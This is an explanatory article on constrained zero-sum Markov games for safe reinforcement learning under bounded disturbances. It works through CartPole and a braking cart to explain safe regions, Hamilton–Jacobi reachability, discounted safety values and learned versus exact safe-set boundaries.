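# Constrained zero-sum Markov games for safe reinforcement learning under adversarial attack

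## The parts of the problem: rewards, an adversary and a safety limit

Reinforcement learning methods train a controller by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a score, called a reward, for each result, and the training procedure adjusts the controller to raise the total reward. Engineers use these methods for walking robots, vehicles and other machines whose best control rule nobody can write by hand. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the machine must not cross, such as a maximum tilt, but mostly assumes that nothing interferes with the machine. Robust reinforcement learning trains for the highest reward under the worst interference, mostly without safety limits. A constrained zero-sum Markov game combines the two by having a controller pursue reward under a safety limit while an opponent disturbs the machine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li,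 Hu and colleagues, 2023) builds its method on this model because a disturbance can both spoil the task and push the machine past its limit.

### One machine and its controller

CartPole, one of the systems Li and colleagues used to test their method, is simple enough to illustrate every definition. It is a simulated cart with a pole that pivots on top. The task is to bring the cart to a target position as fast as possible while keeping the pole within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright.

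The *state* $x$ of this machine consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The *action* $u$ is the horizontal force that the controller applies to the cart, from −1 to 1 in the simulator's units. A *policy* $\pi$ is a control rule that takes the state and returns either an action or a probability distribution from which the controller draws an action. The *reward* $r$ is the score for a single step. For CartPole, a sensible reward increases as the cart nears its target.

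A Markov decision process (MDP), as defined in *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026), consists of states, actions, rewards, a rule for how the state changes, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. This would not hold in CartPole if the state left out angular velocity, because a pole at 0.1 radians may be falling or swinging back up.

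The discount factor shrinks later rewards, so that the controller's objective is the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10. The *value function* $V^\pi(x)$ is this discounted total when the machine starts in state $x$ and follows policy $\pi$. The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$V(x) = \max_u \big\{ r(x,u) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(x')] \big\},$$

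where $x'$ is the next state. In words, a state is worth the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves the two facts that make the equation useful when states and actions are finite in number. First, the right-hand side is a contraction: feed it two different guesses at $V$ and the largest gap between them shrinks by at least the factor $\gamma$, so repeated application homes in on a single answer. Second, some optimal policy looks only at the current state and never randomises. An opponent can take that second fact away.

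### A second force on the cart

*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the model in which two players' actions affect how a shared state changes, and *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) brought it into reinforcement learning. In CartPole, the second player applies another horizontal force to the cart, the *disturbance* $a$, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. The *protagonist* is the policy $\pi$ that chooses $u$, and the *adversary* is the policy $\mu$ that chooses $a$.

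A two-player zero-sum Markov game is the tuple $(\mathcal{X}, \mathcal{U}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \gamma)$: the states, the protagonist's actions, the adversary's actions, the transition probabilities, the reward and the discount factor. Transitions and rewards now depend on $x$, $u$ and $a$ together. "Zero-sum" means that whatever the protagonist gains the adversary loses, so a single reward function serves both, and the objective is

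$$\max_\pi \min_\mu \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(x_t, u_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Littman points out that many of these games have no policy that does best against every opponent, so the inner minimum scores each policy by how it does against its worst-case opponent. The game reduces to an MDP when the adversary has only one action, and to a matrix game (a table of payoffs) when there is only one state.

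### Who moves first

A small matrix game shows why the order of moves matters. Each player picks left or right, and the protagonist earns 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ.

| | Adversary: left | Adversary: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Protagonist: left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Protagonist: right** | 0 | 1 |

If the adversary sees the protagonist's action before choosing, it always picks the other side and the protagonist earns 0. If the protagonist sees the adversary's action first, it can match it and earn 1. When both move at once, a protagonist that always plays left still earns 0 in the worst case, because an adversary that knows the policy will play right. The protagonist can do better by randomising. If it plays left with probability $x$ and the adversary plays left with probability $p$, the expected reward is $xp + (1-x)(1-p)$. The worst case over $p$ is the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$,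 so the best choice is $x = 1/2$, which guarantees an expected reward of one half. Grand-Clément uses the same expression as a running example.

The adversary can limit the protagonist's expected payoff to one half by tossing a fair coin too, so the max-min and the min-max are equal. By the minimax theorem, they are equal in every zero-sum matrix game if both players may randomise. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) illustrates the theorem with matching pennies, the wager version of this game, where the value is 0 and the best strategy is again to play each side with equal probability.

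A Markov game has one such table per state. Write $Q(x,u,a)$ for the reward of the current step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. With simultaneous moves,

$$V(x) = \max_{\pi(\cdot|x)} \min_a \sum_u \pi(u|x)\, Q(x,u,a),$$

and a linear programme finds the best mixture. If the adversary moves second and sees $u$, the formula shrinks to $V(x) = \max_u \min_a Q(x,u,a)$ and a deterministic policy is good enough. What counts is whether the adversary sees the drawn action or only the odds. Li and colleagues in fact use both conventions. When they evaluate a policy, they take the minimum separately for each action $u$, as if the adversary reacted to the draw; when they improve the policy, they take it over the whole mixture. A fair coin in the matching game scores 0 by the first rule and one half by the second. The two rules agree for any policy that does not randomise.

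Littman used a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid to measure how much a learner loses by ignoring its opponent. Ordinary Q-learning, which looks for a deterministic policy, trained for a million steps against a random opponent and then won 99.4 per cent of its games against it. But when Littman froze the policy and trained a challenger to beat it, the policy won none of 5,500 games. Minimax-Q, which solves the matrix game at each state, trained against a learner of the same design and won 37.5 per cent of its games against its own challenger. Optimal play would have broken even, so minimax-Q's training had not converged, but it still did far better than Q-learning against a trained challenger.

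### What the attacker can and cannot do

In the constrained games of Li and colleagues, the attacker can only choose a disturbance of limited size, which enters the dynamics $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, a_t)$ alongside the control action. The function $f$ is deterministic, so all the uncertainty comes from the two players. The protagonist sees the true state. The model does not cover attackers that forge sensor readings, rewrite the reward or tamper with the policy. Ding treats a controller that sees only part of the state as a different problem, the partially observable MDP.

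The adversary's force can represent more than physical pushes. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, observe that an error in the simulator acts much like an extra force. Unexpectedly high friction, for instance, acts as a push against the direction of motion. Li and colleagues also count sensor noise as a disturbance, but the adversary's force can represent it only up to a point. A controller that misreads the pole's angle applies the wrong force, which resembles a push on the cart. However, a bad enough misreading can make the controller apply −1 instead of 1, an error of 2, while the adversary's force is limited to 0.5.

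The bound on the adversary's strength is a substantive part of the problem, and any guarantee holds only within it. With a bound of zero, the game is ordinary reinforcement learning. Pinto and colleagues note that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the protagonist from doing its task, so the protagonist learns nothing from training.

### Training against a learned attacker

Pinto and colleagues turned the game into a training method for neural networks. Both players see the state and act at every step, and the adversary receives the negative of the protagonist's reward. Training alternates between improving the protagonist for some iterations against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed protagonist. On a pendulum task much like CartPole, the adversary pushes on the centre of the pole. It learned to push in the direction of travel when the cart moves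 fast and the pole stands upright, so that the cart must speed up further to keep the pole from falling and may run out of track. Pushing the other way would have been a weaker attack, since the protagonist could slow down.

The comparison covered five simulated machines, with 50 training runs on each. In tests without any disturbance, the best adversarially trained policy scored higher than the best ordinary one on HalfCheetah, a running robot (5,444 against 5,093), and on the two-legged Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418). It scored slightly lower on two others and tied on the pendulum. The results were more persuasive when Pinto and colleagues changed the machines' mass or friction after training. The adversarially trained policies then kept more of their reward than the ordinary ones did, and for HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper this held over most combinations of mass and friction.

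This set-up measures performance only by reward. When the protagonist falls, it loses only the reward it would have collected by staying up, so a risky gait scores higher than a safer one if it collects enough reward before the fall.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, argue that a pure worst-case adversary keeps pushing the machine into hopeless positions from which the protagonist learns little. Their method, RACER, gives the adversary the reward $-(r + R(x))$, where $R(x)$ grows as the machine nears failure, for example as a walker's torso sinks too low. The adversary therefore gets less reward for pushing a machine that is already in trouble, and it eases off there. Its reward is no longer the exact negative of the protagonist's, so the game is no longer strictly zero-sum. RACER also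 penalises disagreement between the two networks that estimate future reward, because the training algorithm uses the lower estimate, which is too pessimistic when the gap between them is wide.

Wu and colleagues tested the result by freezing each trained protagonist and training a new adversary against it. Averaged over five runs, RACER scored 299.9 on a walking task where the 2017 method scored 257.7, and 310.1 against 268.1 on a running task. On a hopping task it scored 190.1 against 153.4, but the spread between runs was as large as the score. The methods tied on cart-and-pole balancing.

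For safety, whether the adversary strengthens or weakens its attack in risky states matters more than by how much. RACER's adversary weakens its attack in these states, where an attacker trying to make the walker fall would attack hardest. Wu and colleagues also tried an adversary that attacked harder in risky states, but it severely destabilised training. RACER's protagonist gets better at earning reward under disturbance, but it still has no hard safety limit.

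### The safety limit

Li and colleagues add the limit as a function $h(x)$, the *safety margin*, which is negative exactly when the machine violates the limit. For CartPole, $h(x) = 0.2 - |\theta|$, where $\theta$ is the pole's angle. The margin is 0.2 when the pole is upright, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The states with $h(x) \ge 0$ form the *constraint set*. The constrained game is the tuple $(\mathcal{X}, \mathcal{U}, \mathcal{A}, f, r, h, \gamma)$, and $h(x_t) \ge 0$ must hold at every step. This requirement is stricter than a budget on expected cost, which allows occasional violations if the average stays low.

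Machines often have several limits, and the margin is then the smallest of the individual margins. The walker that Li and colleagues tested must keep its torso within 0.25 radians of upright and at a height $z$ between 1.0 and 1.8, which gives

$$h(x) = \min\{\,0.25 - |\theta|,\; z - 1.0,\; 1.8 - z\,\}.$$

A walker with a tilt of 0.1 at height 1.05 has margins of 0.15, 0.05 and 0.75, so $h = 0.05$, and the low torso is closest to violating a limit. With a tilt of 0.3 at height 1.4, $h = -0.05$, even though the height is well within its limits. Adding the margins would have let the spare height offset the excess tilt. The minimum compares radians with units of height, so rescaling one margin can change which is smallest, but not whether the state violates a limit.

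A limit that must hold at every step also makes randomising less useful. Suppose that a mismatch in the matching game broke the machine. Choosing by a fair coin would avoid the break half the time, but the limit applies to the worst case, in which the machine still breaks. Li and colleagues therefore let the reward-seeking policy randomise but keep the policy used only for safety deterministic.

Because the model includes both reward and safety margin, it can distinguish two kinds of attack. A *performance attack* is a disturbance chosen to lower the reward, and a *safety attack* is one chosen to break the safety limit. In CartPole, a performance attack holds the cart back from its target. A safety attack may instead push the cart towards the target, which briefly raises the reward but tips the pole over backwards. An adversary trained only to reduce reward has no particular reason to find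 that push, so a protagonist that has withstood it may never have faced the attack that makes the pole fall.

A positive margin now does not guarantee a positive margin later. A pole at 0.19 radians that is falling fast satisfies the limit, but the protagonist may not be able to apply enough force to save it. A controller can keep within the limit for ever against every allowed disturbance only if it starts from certain states, called the safe region. A protagonist that maximises only reward will ignore safety, while one that maximises only the margin will balance the pole but have no reason to move towards the target. The problem is to decide what the protagonist should maximise when an attacker can threaten both the reward and the limit.

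## Braking before a wall: which states can be kept safe against any disturbance

A cart that must stop before it hits a wall has a safe region simple enough to work out by hand. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses this cart to test a method that learns safe regions. The paper comes from the same group as the dual-robustness work.

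The state is the pair $(x, v)$, where $x$ now stands for the cart's position alone and $v$ for its velocity. The controller adds an acceleration $u$ between −1 and 1, and the adversary adds an acceleration $a$ between −0.5 and 0.5. The simulator advances in steps of 0.005 time units:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.005\,v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.005\,(u_t + a_t).$$

Engineers call this system the double integrator because integrating acceleration gives velocity, and integrating velocity gives position. The position $x$ and velocity $v$ must both stay within ±2, so the track has a wall at each end and a speed limit in each direction. The safety margin $h$ is the smallest of the four distances to these limits, $h = \min\{2-x,\; x+2,\; 2-v,\; v+2\}$.

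### Stopping distances

The time step is so short that treating time as continuous loses almost nothing. A cart that moves at speed $v$ and slows at a constant rate $b$ travels $v^2/(2b)$ before it stops. With no disturbance the controller can brake at $b = 1$, so the cart needs a distance of $v^2/2$. The worst disturbance pushes it towards the wall with 0.5 the whole way, which leaves $b = 0.5$ and doubles the distance to $v^2$. (Adding up the simulator's steps exactly gives $v^2 + 0.0025v$.)

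A cart at $x = 1$, moving at $v = 1.2$ towards the wall at $x = 2$, is within every limit, with a margin of 0.8. Without a disturbance, it needs a distance of 0.72 to stop, so it can stop 0.28 short of the wall. Against the worst disturbance, it needs 1.44. Even if the controller brakes at full force from this instant, the cart hits the wall about 215 steps later at a speed of 0.66. The fastest speed at $x = 1$ that is safe under any disturbance is 1.

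The same test applies to every state. A cart moving right is safe when $x + v^2 \le 2$, and a cart moving left is safe under the mirror-image condition. At speed $v$ the safe positions therefore run from −2 to $2 - v^2$, a stretch of length $4 - v^2$. Adding up these stretches, and doubling the result to include carts that move left, gives the area of the region:

$$2\int_0^2 (4 - v^2)\,dv = \tfrac{32}{3} \approx 10.7.$$

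Without a disturbance, $v^2/2$ replaces $v^2$ and the area is $40/3$, or about 13.3. The constraint set is a four-by-four square with area 16. So a sixth of the states that currently satisfy the limits cannot be kept safe even without a disturbance, and a third cannot be kept safe against the worst one.

The region of area 10.7 is the cart's safe region, called the *maximal robust invariant set*. "Maximal" means that it contains every state that some policy could keep safe. A particular policy may keep only part of it safe. For example, if a controller never brakes with more than 0.75, the worst push reduces its net braking to 0.25. The cart then needs a distance of $2v^2$ to stop, and the safe area shrinks to 7.5.

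### How strong a disturbance to plan for

All of these areas depend on the assumed limit of 0.5.

| Bound on the disturbance | Braking left over | Stopping distance | Area of the safe region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $v^2/2$ | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $v^2$ | 10.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $5v^2$ | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0 | the cart cannot stop | 0 |

Raising the disturbance bound from 0 to 0.5 shrinks the safe set by 2.7 units of area, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 shrinks it by another 5.9. At 0.9, no speed above 0.89 is safe, even with the whole track to brake in. A guarantee based on a low bound no longer holds under a stronger disturbance, but a high bound may leave the machine too few safe states to do its job.

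No theorem gives the right bound on the disturbance. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats the bound as part of the operational design domain, the conditions in which the machine is supposed to work. For a simulated four-legged robot, it allows a push of up to 50 newtons in any direction, anywhere on the torso. *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances* (2024) recommends a physically plausible bound of the same order of magnitude as the control, and trains against disturbances whose bound rises in steps towards that level.

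The disturbance scale can also be chosen after training. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, feed it to the network as an input so that an operator can adjust it. They used 0.1 for a simulated racing car and 0.2 for a physical model car, where the disturbance also had to account for about 50 milliseconds of delay and for differences between the car and its simulator. The model car drove ten laps without a collision. Without the safety system, the same driving program had three collisions on its first lap. This is good evidence for using 0.2 on that car and track, although they did not derive the value from the delay.

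Engineers can also estimate the bound from data. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, describes a Bayesian method that starts from a cautious bound and relaxes or tightens it as measurements arrive. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the measured disturbances and uses a confidence interval at each state as the local bound. The guarantee then holds only with high probability. Each new bound also requires a new safe region, which takes too long to compute during operation for most realistic machines. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calibrates the bound from data inside a learned simulator.

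*From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025) studies a difficulty with local bounds for drones in wind. Planning everywhere for the strongest wind on the map is very conservative if that wind blows in only one place. Preparing safe regions for different wind strengths and switching between them as the measured wind changes is less conservative, but it can fail because each region guarantees safety only if the present wind lasts. Suppose that the braking cart is at $x = 0$ in calm air, moving at 1.9. It needs a distance of 1.81 to stop and the wall is 2 away, so the calm-air region includes this state. If a push of 0.5 toward the wall begins at $x = 1$, the cart enters the windy stretch at 1.27 and needs another 1.61 to stop, but the wall is only 1 away.

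Tonkens and colleagues get around this by converting changes over space into changes over time. Multiplying the most the wind can change per metre by the drone's top speed gives a limit on how fast the wind can grow at the drone. They train safety values for disturbances that grow at various rates. In flight, the system measures the current wind and its rate of change, and assumes that the growth will continue. The method needs a known limit on how sharply the wind varies and a fallback area where the drone can withstand the strongest wind.

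### When nobody knows which starts are feasible

For a machine without a stopping-distance formula, the designer does not know in advance which starting states a controller could keep safe. This is a problem for worst-case training if the adversary may also choose the cart's starting state, because it will choose one such as $x = 1.9$ and $v = 1.9$, from which every policy crashes. All policies then have the same worst-case score, so training cannot improve it.

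*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with an example similar to the braking cart. A car closes in on the car ahead, and two parameters set the initial difference in speed and the maximum acceleration that the weather allows. In a bad enough snowstorm, no policy can avoid the collision, so a policy trained only on the worst case never learns to drive in good weather.

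Feasibility-Guided Exploration, the method of So and colleagues, learns the feasible starts and the policy together. If the dynamics are deterministic, a single safe run proves that its start is feasible, while a crash may only mean that the policy is still poor. The method therefore trains a classifier on a mixture of starts that some earlier policy survived and fresh runs of the current policy. An infeasible start never produces a safe run, so an ideal classifier gives it a probability of zero. Putting more weight on the proven starts makes the classifier less likely to reject a feasible start because the current policy fails there. Training then draws extra starts from the rejected region, in case some of them are feasible, and repeats proven starts on which the current policy does badly.

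On a simulated hopping robot, the method eventually drew a third of its samples from a small gap between two platforms, where the robot learned to recover. Across the tasks in that simulator, So and colleagues report over 50 per cent more coverage of hard starting conditions than the best earlier method. They count a start as feasible only if at least one of the compared methods made it safe, so the score leaves out feasible starts on which every method failed.

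The asymmetry does not carry over from So and colleagues' setting, where the adversary makes a single choice at the start, to a game in which the adversary acts at every step. In such a game, a safe run may only mean that the adversary played badly, so designers need a quantity that already accounts for the worst disturbance.

### The safety value

The *safety value* of a state is the lowest margin that will ever occur from there. Li and colleagues define it at three levels. With both policies fixed, $V_h^{\pi,\mu}(x)$ is the minimum of $h$ along the one trajectory that follows from state $x$. With only the protagonist's policy fixed, $V_h^{\pi}(x)$ is the lowest such number over all adversaries, so it measures how well that policy protects the machine. The optimal safety value lets the protagonist choose its policy too:

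$$V_h^*(x) = \max_\pi \min_\mu \min_{t \ge 0} h(x_t).$$

For any cart moving right, the safety value against the worst disturbance is the smaller of $h$ and $2 - x - v^2$. At $x = 1$ and $v = 1.2$, the cart's braking distance under that disturbance is 1.44, but the wall is only 1 away, so the value is −0.44. With no disturbance, the value would be 0.28.

The maximal robust invariant set is the set of states with $V_h^* \ge 0$. It always contains a policy's own safe set, where $V_h^\pi \ge 0$. Both value functions depend only on the worst moment, unlike an ordinary value function, which adds up rewards and so lets a good stretch make up for a bad moment.

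The worst moment comes either now or later, which gives a recursion:

$$V_h^*(x) = \min\Big\{ h(x),\; \max_u \min_a V_h^*(x') \Big\}, \qquad x' = f(x,u,a).$$

The first entry in the braces is the present margin, and the second is the best future the protagonist can secure when the adversary responds with its worst disturbance. A controller that only maximises the safety value stays as far as it can from every limit, so Li and colleagues train a separate policy to pursue reward inside the region.

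### Isaacs's games and Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The recursion is older than its use in reinforcement learning. In the 1950s the mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of differential games, in which two opponents steer a system that moves in continuous time, such as a missile chasing an aircraft. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability applies this theory to safety. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the safety value in this form, as the outcome of a zero-sum game between control and disturbance. Over a finite period that ends at time $T$, the value satisfies

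$$\min\Big\{ h(x) - V,\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_a \frac{\partial V}{\partial x} \cdot f(x,u,a) \Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = h(x),$$

where $f$ now gives the state's rate of change. At least one of the two terms must be zero. If $h(x) = V$, the worst moment is now. Otherwise it lies ahead, and the value stays constant along the trajectory while both sides play their best.

The cart makes this easy to check. Its position changes at rate $v$ and its velocity at rate $u + a$, so the max-min term is

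$$v\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x} + \max_u \min_a \frac{\partial V}{\partial v}(u+a) = v\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x} + 0.5\,\Big|\frac{\partial V}{\partial v}\Big|.$$

The controller adds 1 times the size of the slope in $v$, and the adversary subtracts 0.5 times that size. For a cart moving right, the stopping-distance formula $V = 2 - x - v^2$ has slopes −1 in $x$ and $-2v$ in $v$, so the expression becomes $-v + 0.5 \cdot 2v = 0$, as the equation requires. The calculation also confirms that both sides should use full force, which control engineers call bang-bang control. The order of moves makes no difference here because $u$ and $a$ enter as separate terms of a sum.

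Most machines have no such formula, so the classical method solves the equation on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, the grid has 10,000 points for the cart's two state variables and a trillion for a machine with six. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at fewer than six state variables. Reinforcement learning offers a way past this limit because a network can learn the value from sampled states.

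### Why the recursion needs a discount

The Bellman equation for rewards is a contraction, so repeated updates converge to a single answer. The safety recursion is not a contraction and can have more than one solution. For a machine that stays forever in one state with a margin of 1, the recursion reduces to $V = \min\{1, V\}$. The correct answer is 1, but 0 and −7 also satisfy the equation, so an algorithm that starts from a guess of −7 stays there.

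*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes the standard remedy, which Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019. It mixes a little of the present margin into every update. Li and colleagues extend it to the game against an adversary, with a discount factor $\gamma_h$ between 0 and 1 that is separate from the discount on rewards:

$$[T_h V](x) = (1-\gamma_h)\,h(x) + \gamma_h \min\Big\{h(x),\; \max_u \min_a V(x')\Big\}.$$

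One can read $1 - \gamma_h$ as the probability that the run ends at the current step. For the machine that never moves, one update with $\gamma_h = 0.99$ changes a guess of −7 to −6.92. Further updates bring it gradually closer to 1, which is now the only solution.

To see that this operator is a contraction, suppose that two guesses differ by at most $d$ at any state. Their values under the best reply to the worst disturbance then also differ by at most $d$, because taking a maximum or a minimum cannot widen the gap. The same is true of taking the minimum with $h(x)$. Multiplying by $\gamma_h$ reduces the gap to at most $\gamma_h d$, and adding the same term $(1-\gamma_h)h(x)$ to both leaves it unchanged.

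### Policy iteration

Li and colleagues use the operator in a policy iteration algorithm that alternates between two steps. The evaluation step computes the discounted safety value $V^{\pi_k}$ of the current policy $\pi_k$ against the worst adversary. The improvement step then forms the policy $\pi_{k+1}$ by choosing, in every state, the action with the best worst-case next value.

For the cart that never brakes with more than 0.75, evaluation without a discount gives a value of $2 - x - 2v^2$ wherever the wall is the threat. This value rises as the speed falls, so the first improvement step switches to full braking there. More complicated machines need more rounds of evaluation and improvement, but Li and colleagues prove that no round lowers the value in any state.

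Write $T^\pi$ for the discounted operator with the protagonist's policy fixed at $\pi$ and the adversary free. Like $T_h$, it is monotone, meaning that a higher guess never gives a lower result. Evaluation gives $V^{\pi_k} = T^{\pi_k} V^{\pi_k}$. The new policy picks the best available actions, so

$$V^{\pi_k} \;\le\; T_h V^{\pi_k} \;=\; T^{\pi_{k+1}} V^{\pi_k}.$$

Applying $T^{\pi_{k+1}}$ to $V^{\pi_k}$ therefore never lowers the value. By monotonicity, further applications don't lower it either. Because the operator is a contraction, repeated applications converge to $V^{\pi_{k+1}}$, so $V^{\pi_{k+1}} \ge V^{\pi_k}$. The same argument with $T_h$ shows that no policy's value exceeds the fixed point of $T_h$. The values never decrease and are bounded above, so they converge. If an improvement step leaves the value unchanged, that value satisfies $V = T_h V$, and it is the only one that does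 because $T_h$ is a contraction.

The convergence proof applies to finite tables of states and actions. It shows convergence to the discounted safety value, but the maximal robust invariant set depends on the undiscounted value. Li and colleagues show that the two values agree in the limit as $\gamma_h$ goes to 1, and from then on they assume that $\gamma_h$ is close enough to 1.

### Failures that the discount hides

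How close is close enough depends on how far ahead the failure lies. Suppose that a machine has a margin of 1 for $k$ steps and −0.5 for ever after, whatever the controller does. Its true safety value is −0.5 from the start. One step before the failure the discounted value is $(1-\gamma_h) - 0.5\gamma_h = 1 - 1.5\gamma_h$, and $k$ steps before, it is

$$1 - 1.5\,\gamma_h^{\,k}.$$

This is positive when $\gamma_h^k$ is below two thirds. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, an inevitable failure looks safe if it is 41 or more steps away. This threshold is 4 steps with $\gamma_h = 0.9$ and 406 with $\gamma_h = 0.999$.

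On the braking cart, 41 steps last only a fifth of a time unit. A cart at $x = 1$ with $v = 1.2$ hits the wall after about 215 steps, and the true safety value of this state is −0.44. Its discounted value is about −0.24 with $\gamma_h = 0.999$, which correctly classifies the state as unsafe, but about 0.5 with $\gamma_h = 0.99$, which wrongly classifies it as safe.

If the discounted recursion is solved exactly, its only possible error is to classify an unsafe state as safe. The discounted operator averages the present margin with a number that is never larger, so its result is at least as high as that of the plain recursion. If there are finitely many states, some $\gamma_h$ below 1 classifies all of them correctly. No such $\gamma_h$ exists for the continuous cart, because a cart just outside the true boundary crashes by a very small margin and only at the end of a long braking run.

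Other discounts leave the boundary where it is. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply later margins by a shrinking positive factor instead of averaging them, so the margins keep their signs. In the safety setting, the recursion becomes $V(x) = \min\{h(x), \gamma_h V(x')\}$ for a fixed policy, and the failure $k$ steps away gets the value $-0.5\gamma_h^k$, which is negative for every $k$. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their operator is a contraction for systems without an adversary. In the infinite-horizon case, however, the shrinking factor reduces the value of every state that stays safe forever to zero, so the value no longer shows whether a state's safety margin is large or small. A network must also separate zero from numbers such as −0.009, the value of the same failure 400 steps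 away with $\gamma_h = 0.99$.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the sign problem differently, by discounting a reward of 1 for reaching a known safe set without a violation on the way. The discounted reward shrinks with time but stays positive, so discounting does not change which states count as feasible.

With a neural network, slow learning can add to the bias, because each one-step update passes information about a failure back by only one step. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, tested this on a simulated humanoid robot that random events pushed off balance. They trained a network to predict whether a fixed walking policy would keep the robot upright. With the standard discounted update, and $\gamma_h$ rising from 0.9 to 0.99 during training, the network labelled as safe 49 per cent of the states from which the robot would fall. Their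 own method looks a random number of steps ahead along the recorded run, 100 on average, and uses the worst margin in those steps before relying on the network's estimate. It mislabelled 0.2 per cent of these states on flat ground and about 6 per cent on rough ground. On the physical robot, the error rates were 45 per cent with the standard update and 20 per cent with their method.

Chen and colleagues keep the contraction by using the network's estimate only with probability $\delta^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps and $\delta = 0.99$, and ignoring it otherwise. If the method looks only one step ahead, its average target is exactly the discounted one with $\gamma_h = \delta$, and in their tests this version did almost as badly as the standard update, with 47 per cent. Looking further ahead reduces the bias but does not remove it. In the example with margins of 1 and −0.5, the method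 with their settings would first miss a failure 118 steps away instead of 41. The experiments have no adversary, so they test how well a network predicts failures, not how well a policy withstands attack.

### Learned boundaries against exact ones

Li and colleagues checked their method on the braking cart, where the exact answer is known. One network estimates the safety value of each combination of state, control and disturbance, a second chooses controls that raise this estimate, and a third chooses disturbances that lower it. They plotted the learned boundary of the safe set over the exact one, and the curves match well both with and without the adversary. However, they give no error figure, and a grid would also have solved this two-dimensional problem. In their cart-pole and quadrotor tests, they measured reward and violations but did not check the boundary.

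Oh and colleagues made a similar comparison on a pendulum that must stay within 60 degrees of upright while a bounded force disturbs it. The learned region nearly filled the one they computed on a grid, and it was much larger than the regions from two hand-designed safety formulas. All 20 trajectories that they started near the edge of the learned region stayed safe against a disturbance computed to be the worst for that controller.

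Exact comparisons are feasible only up to about six state variables. Teoh and colleagues made one at this size, for a pursuit game between two wheeled robots. Their method, MADR, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation and corrects it with simulated plays, in which one side searches for its best moves while the other follows the current value estimate. In the part of the state space they measured, 7.51 per cent of states are truly unsafe. MADR marked 7.82 per cent as unsafe, while ISAACS, an adversarial learning method much like that of Li and colleagues, marked only 0.37 per cent.

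Teoh and colleagues also report how much each learned region overlaps with the exact one, on a scale where 1 is perfect. MADR scored 0.997 and ISAACS 0.928, although ISAACS missed about 95 per cent of the unsafe states. The scores match an overlap computed on the safe states, which make up more than 92 per cent of the total. A method that called every state safe would therefore have scored about 0.925.

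For systems with more than six dimensions, researchers mostly have to run the learned policy and see whether the machine fails. Teoh and colleagues report that MADR kept a 13-dimensional quadrotor safe in 98.9 per cent of 100,000 runs avoiding a pillar in wind, compared with 86.6 per cent for ISAACS.

Feng and colleagues use no discount. They fix a final time, at which the safety value equals the margin, and train backwards from it in short windows. Each finished window provides the known end point for the window that precedes it in time, so the learning does not need a contraction. For each control and each disturbance, the method compares the two extreme settings and trains the policy network to choose the one that gives that side the better next value. This avoids training two opposed policies against each other. The intended guarantee covers only the chosen period.

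Feng and colleagues tested their method on a 13-dimensional quadrotor that had to fly through a gate. Of the starts that ended in failure, their method had labelled 0.14 per cent safe, while ISAACS had labelled 68 per cent safe. They then looked for a part of each learned region in which they could certify, with near-certain statistical confidence, that at most 1 per cent of runs break the limit. They could certify 3.65 per cent of the state space for their own method, which had labelled 3.73 per cent safe, and none for either competing method. The percentages are small because gravity makes failure unavoidable from most randomly chosen starts. The certified guarantee is also weaker than the definition of the safe region, which allows no failures. In both comparisons, researchers who had developed a competing method ran ISAACS, so its scores may partly reflect their tuning.

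The largest system that Feng and colleagues tried has 80 dimensions, and its exact answer is known because it splits into small independent pieces. Their method wrongly labelled about 2 per cent of the states on one side of the boundary and almost none on the other, but a solver built for a single player did equally well. The method also considers only full-force controls. These are optimal for the braking cart in continuous time, but Feng and colleagues note that in discrete time the restriction keeps the method from converging to the exact solution, and that tasks such as handling objects need finer control.

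## Constrained Markov decision processes: limiting expected cost

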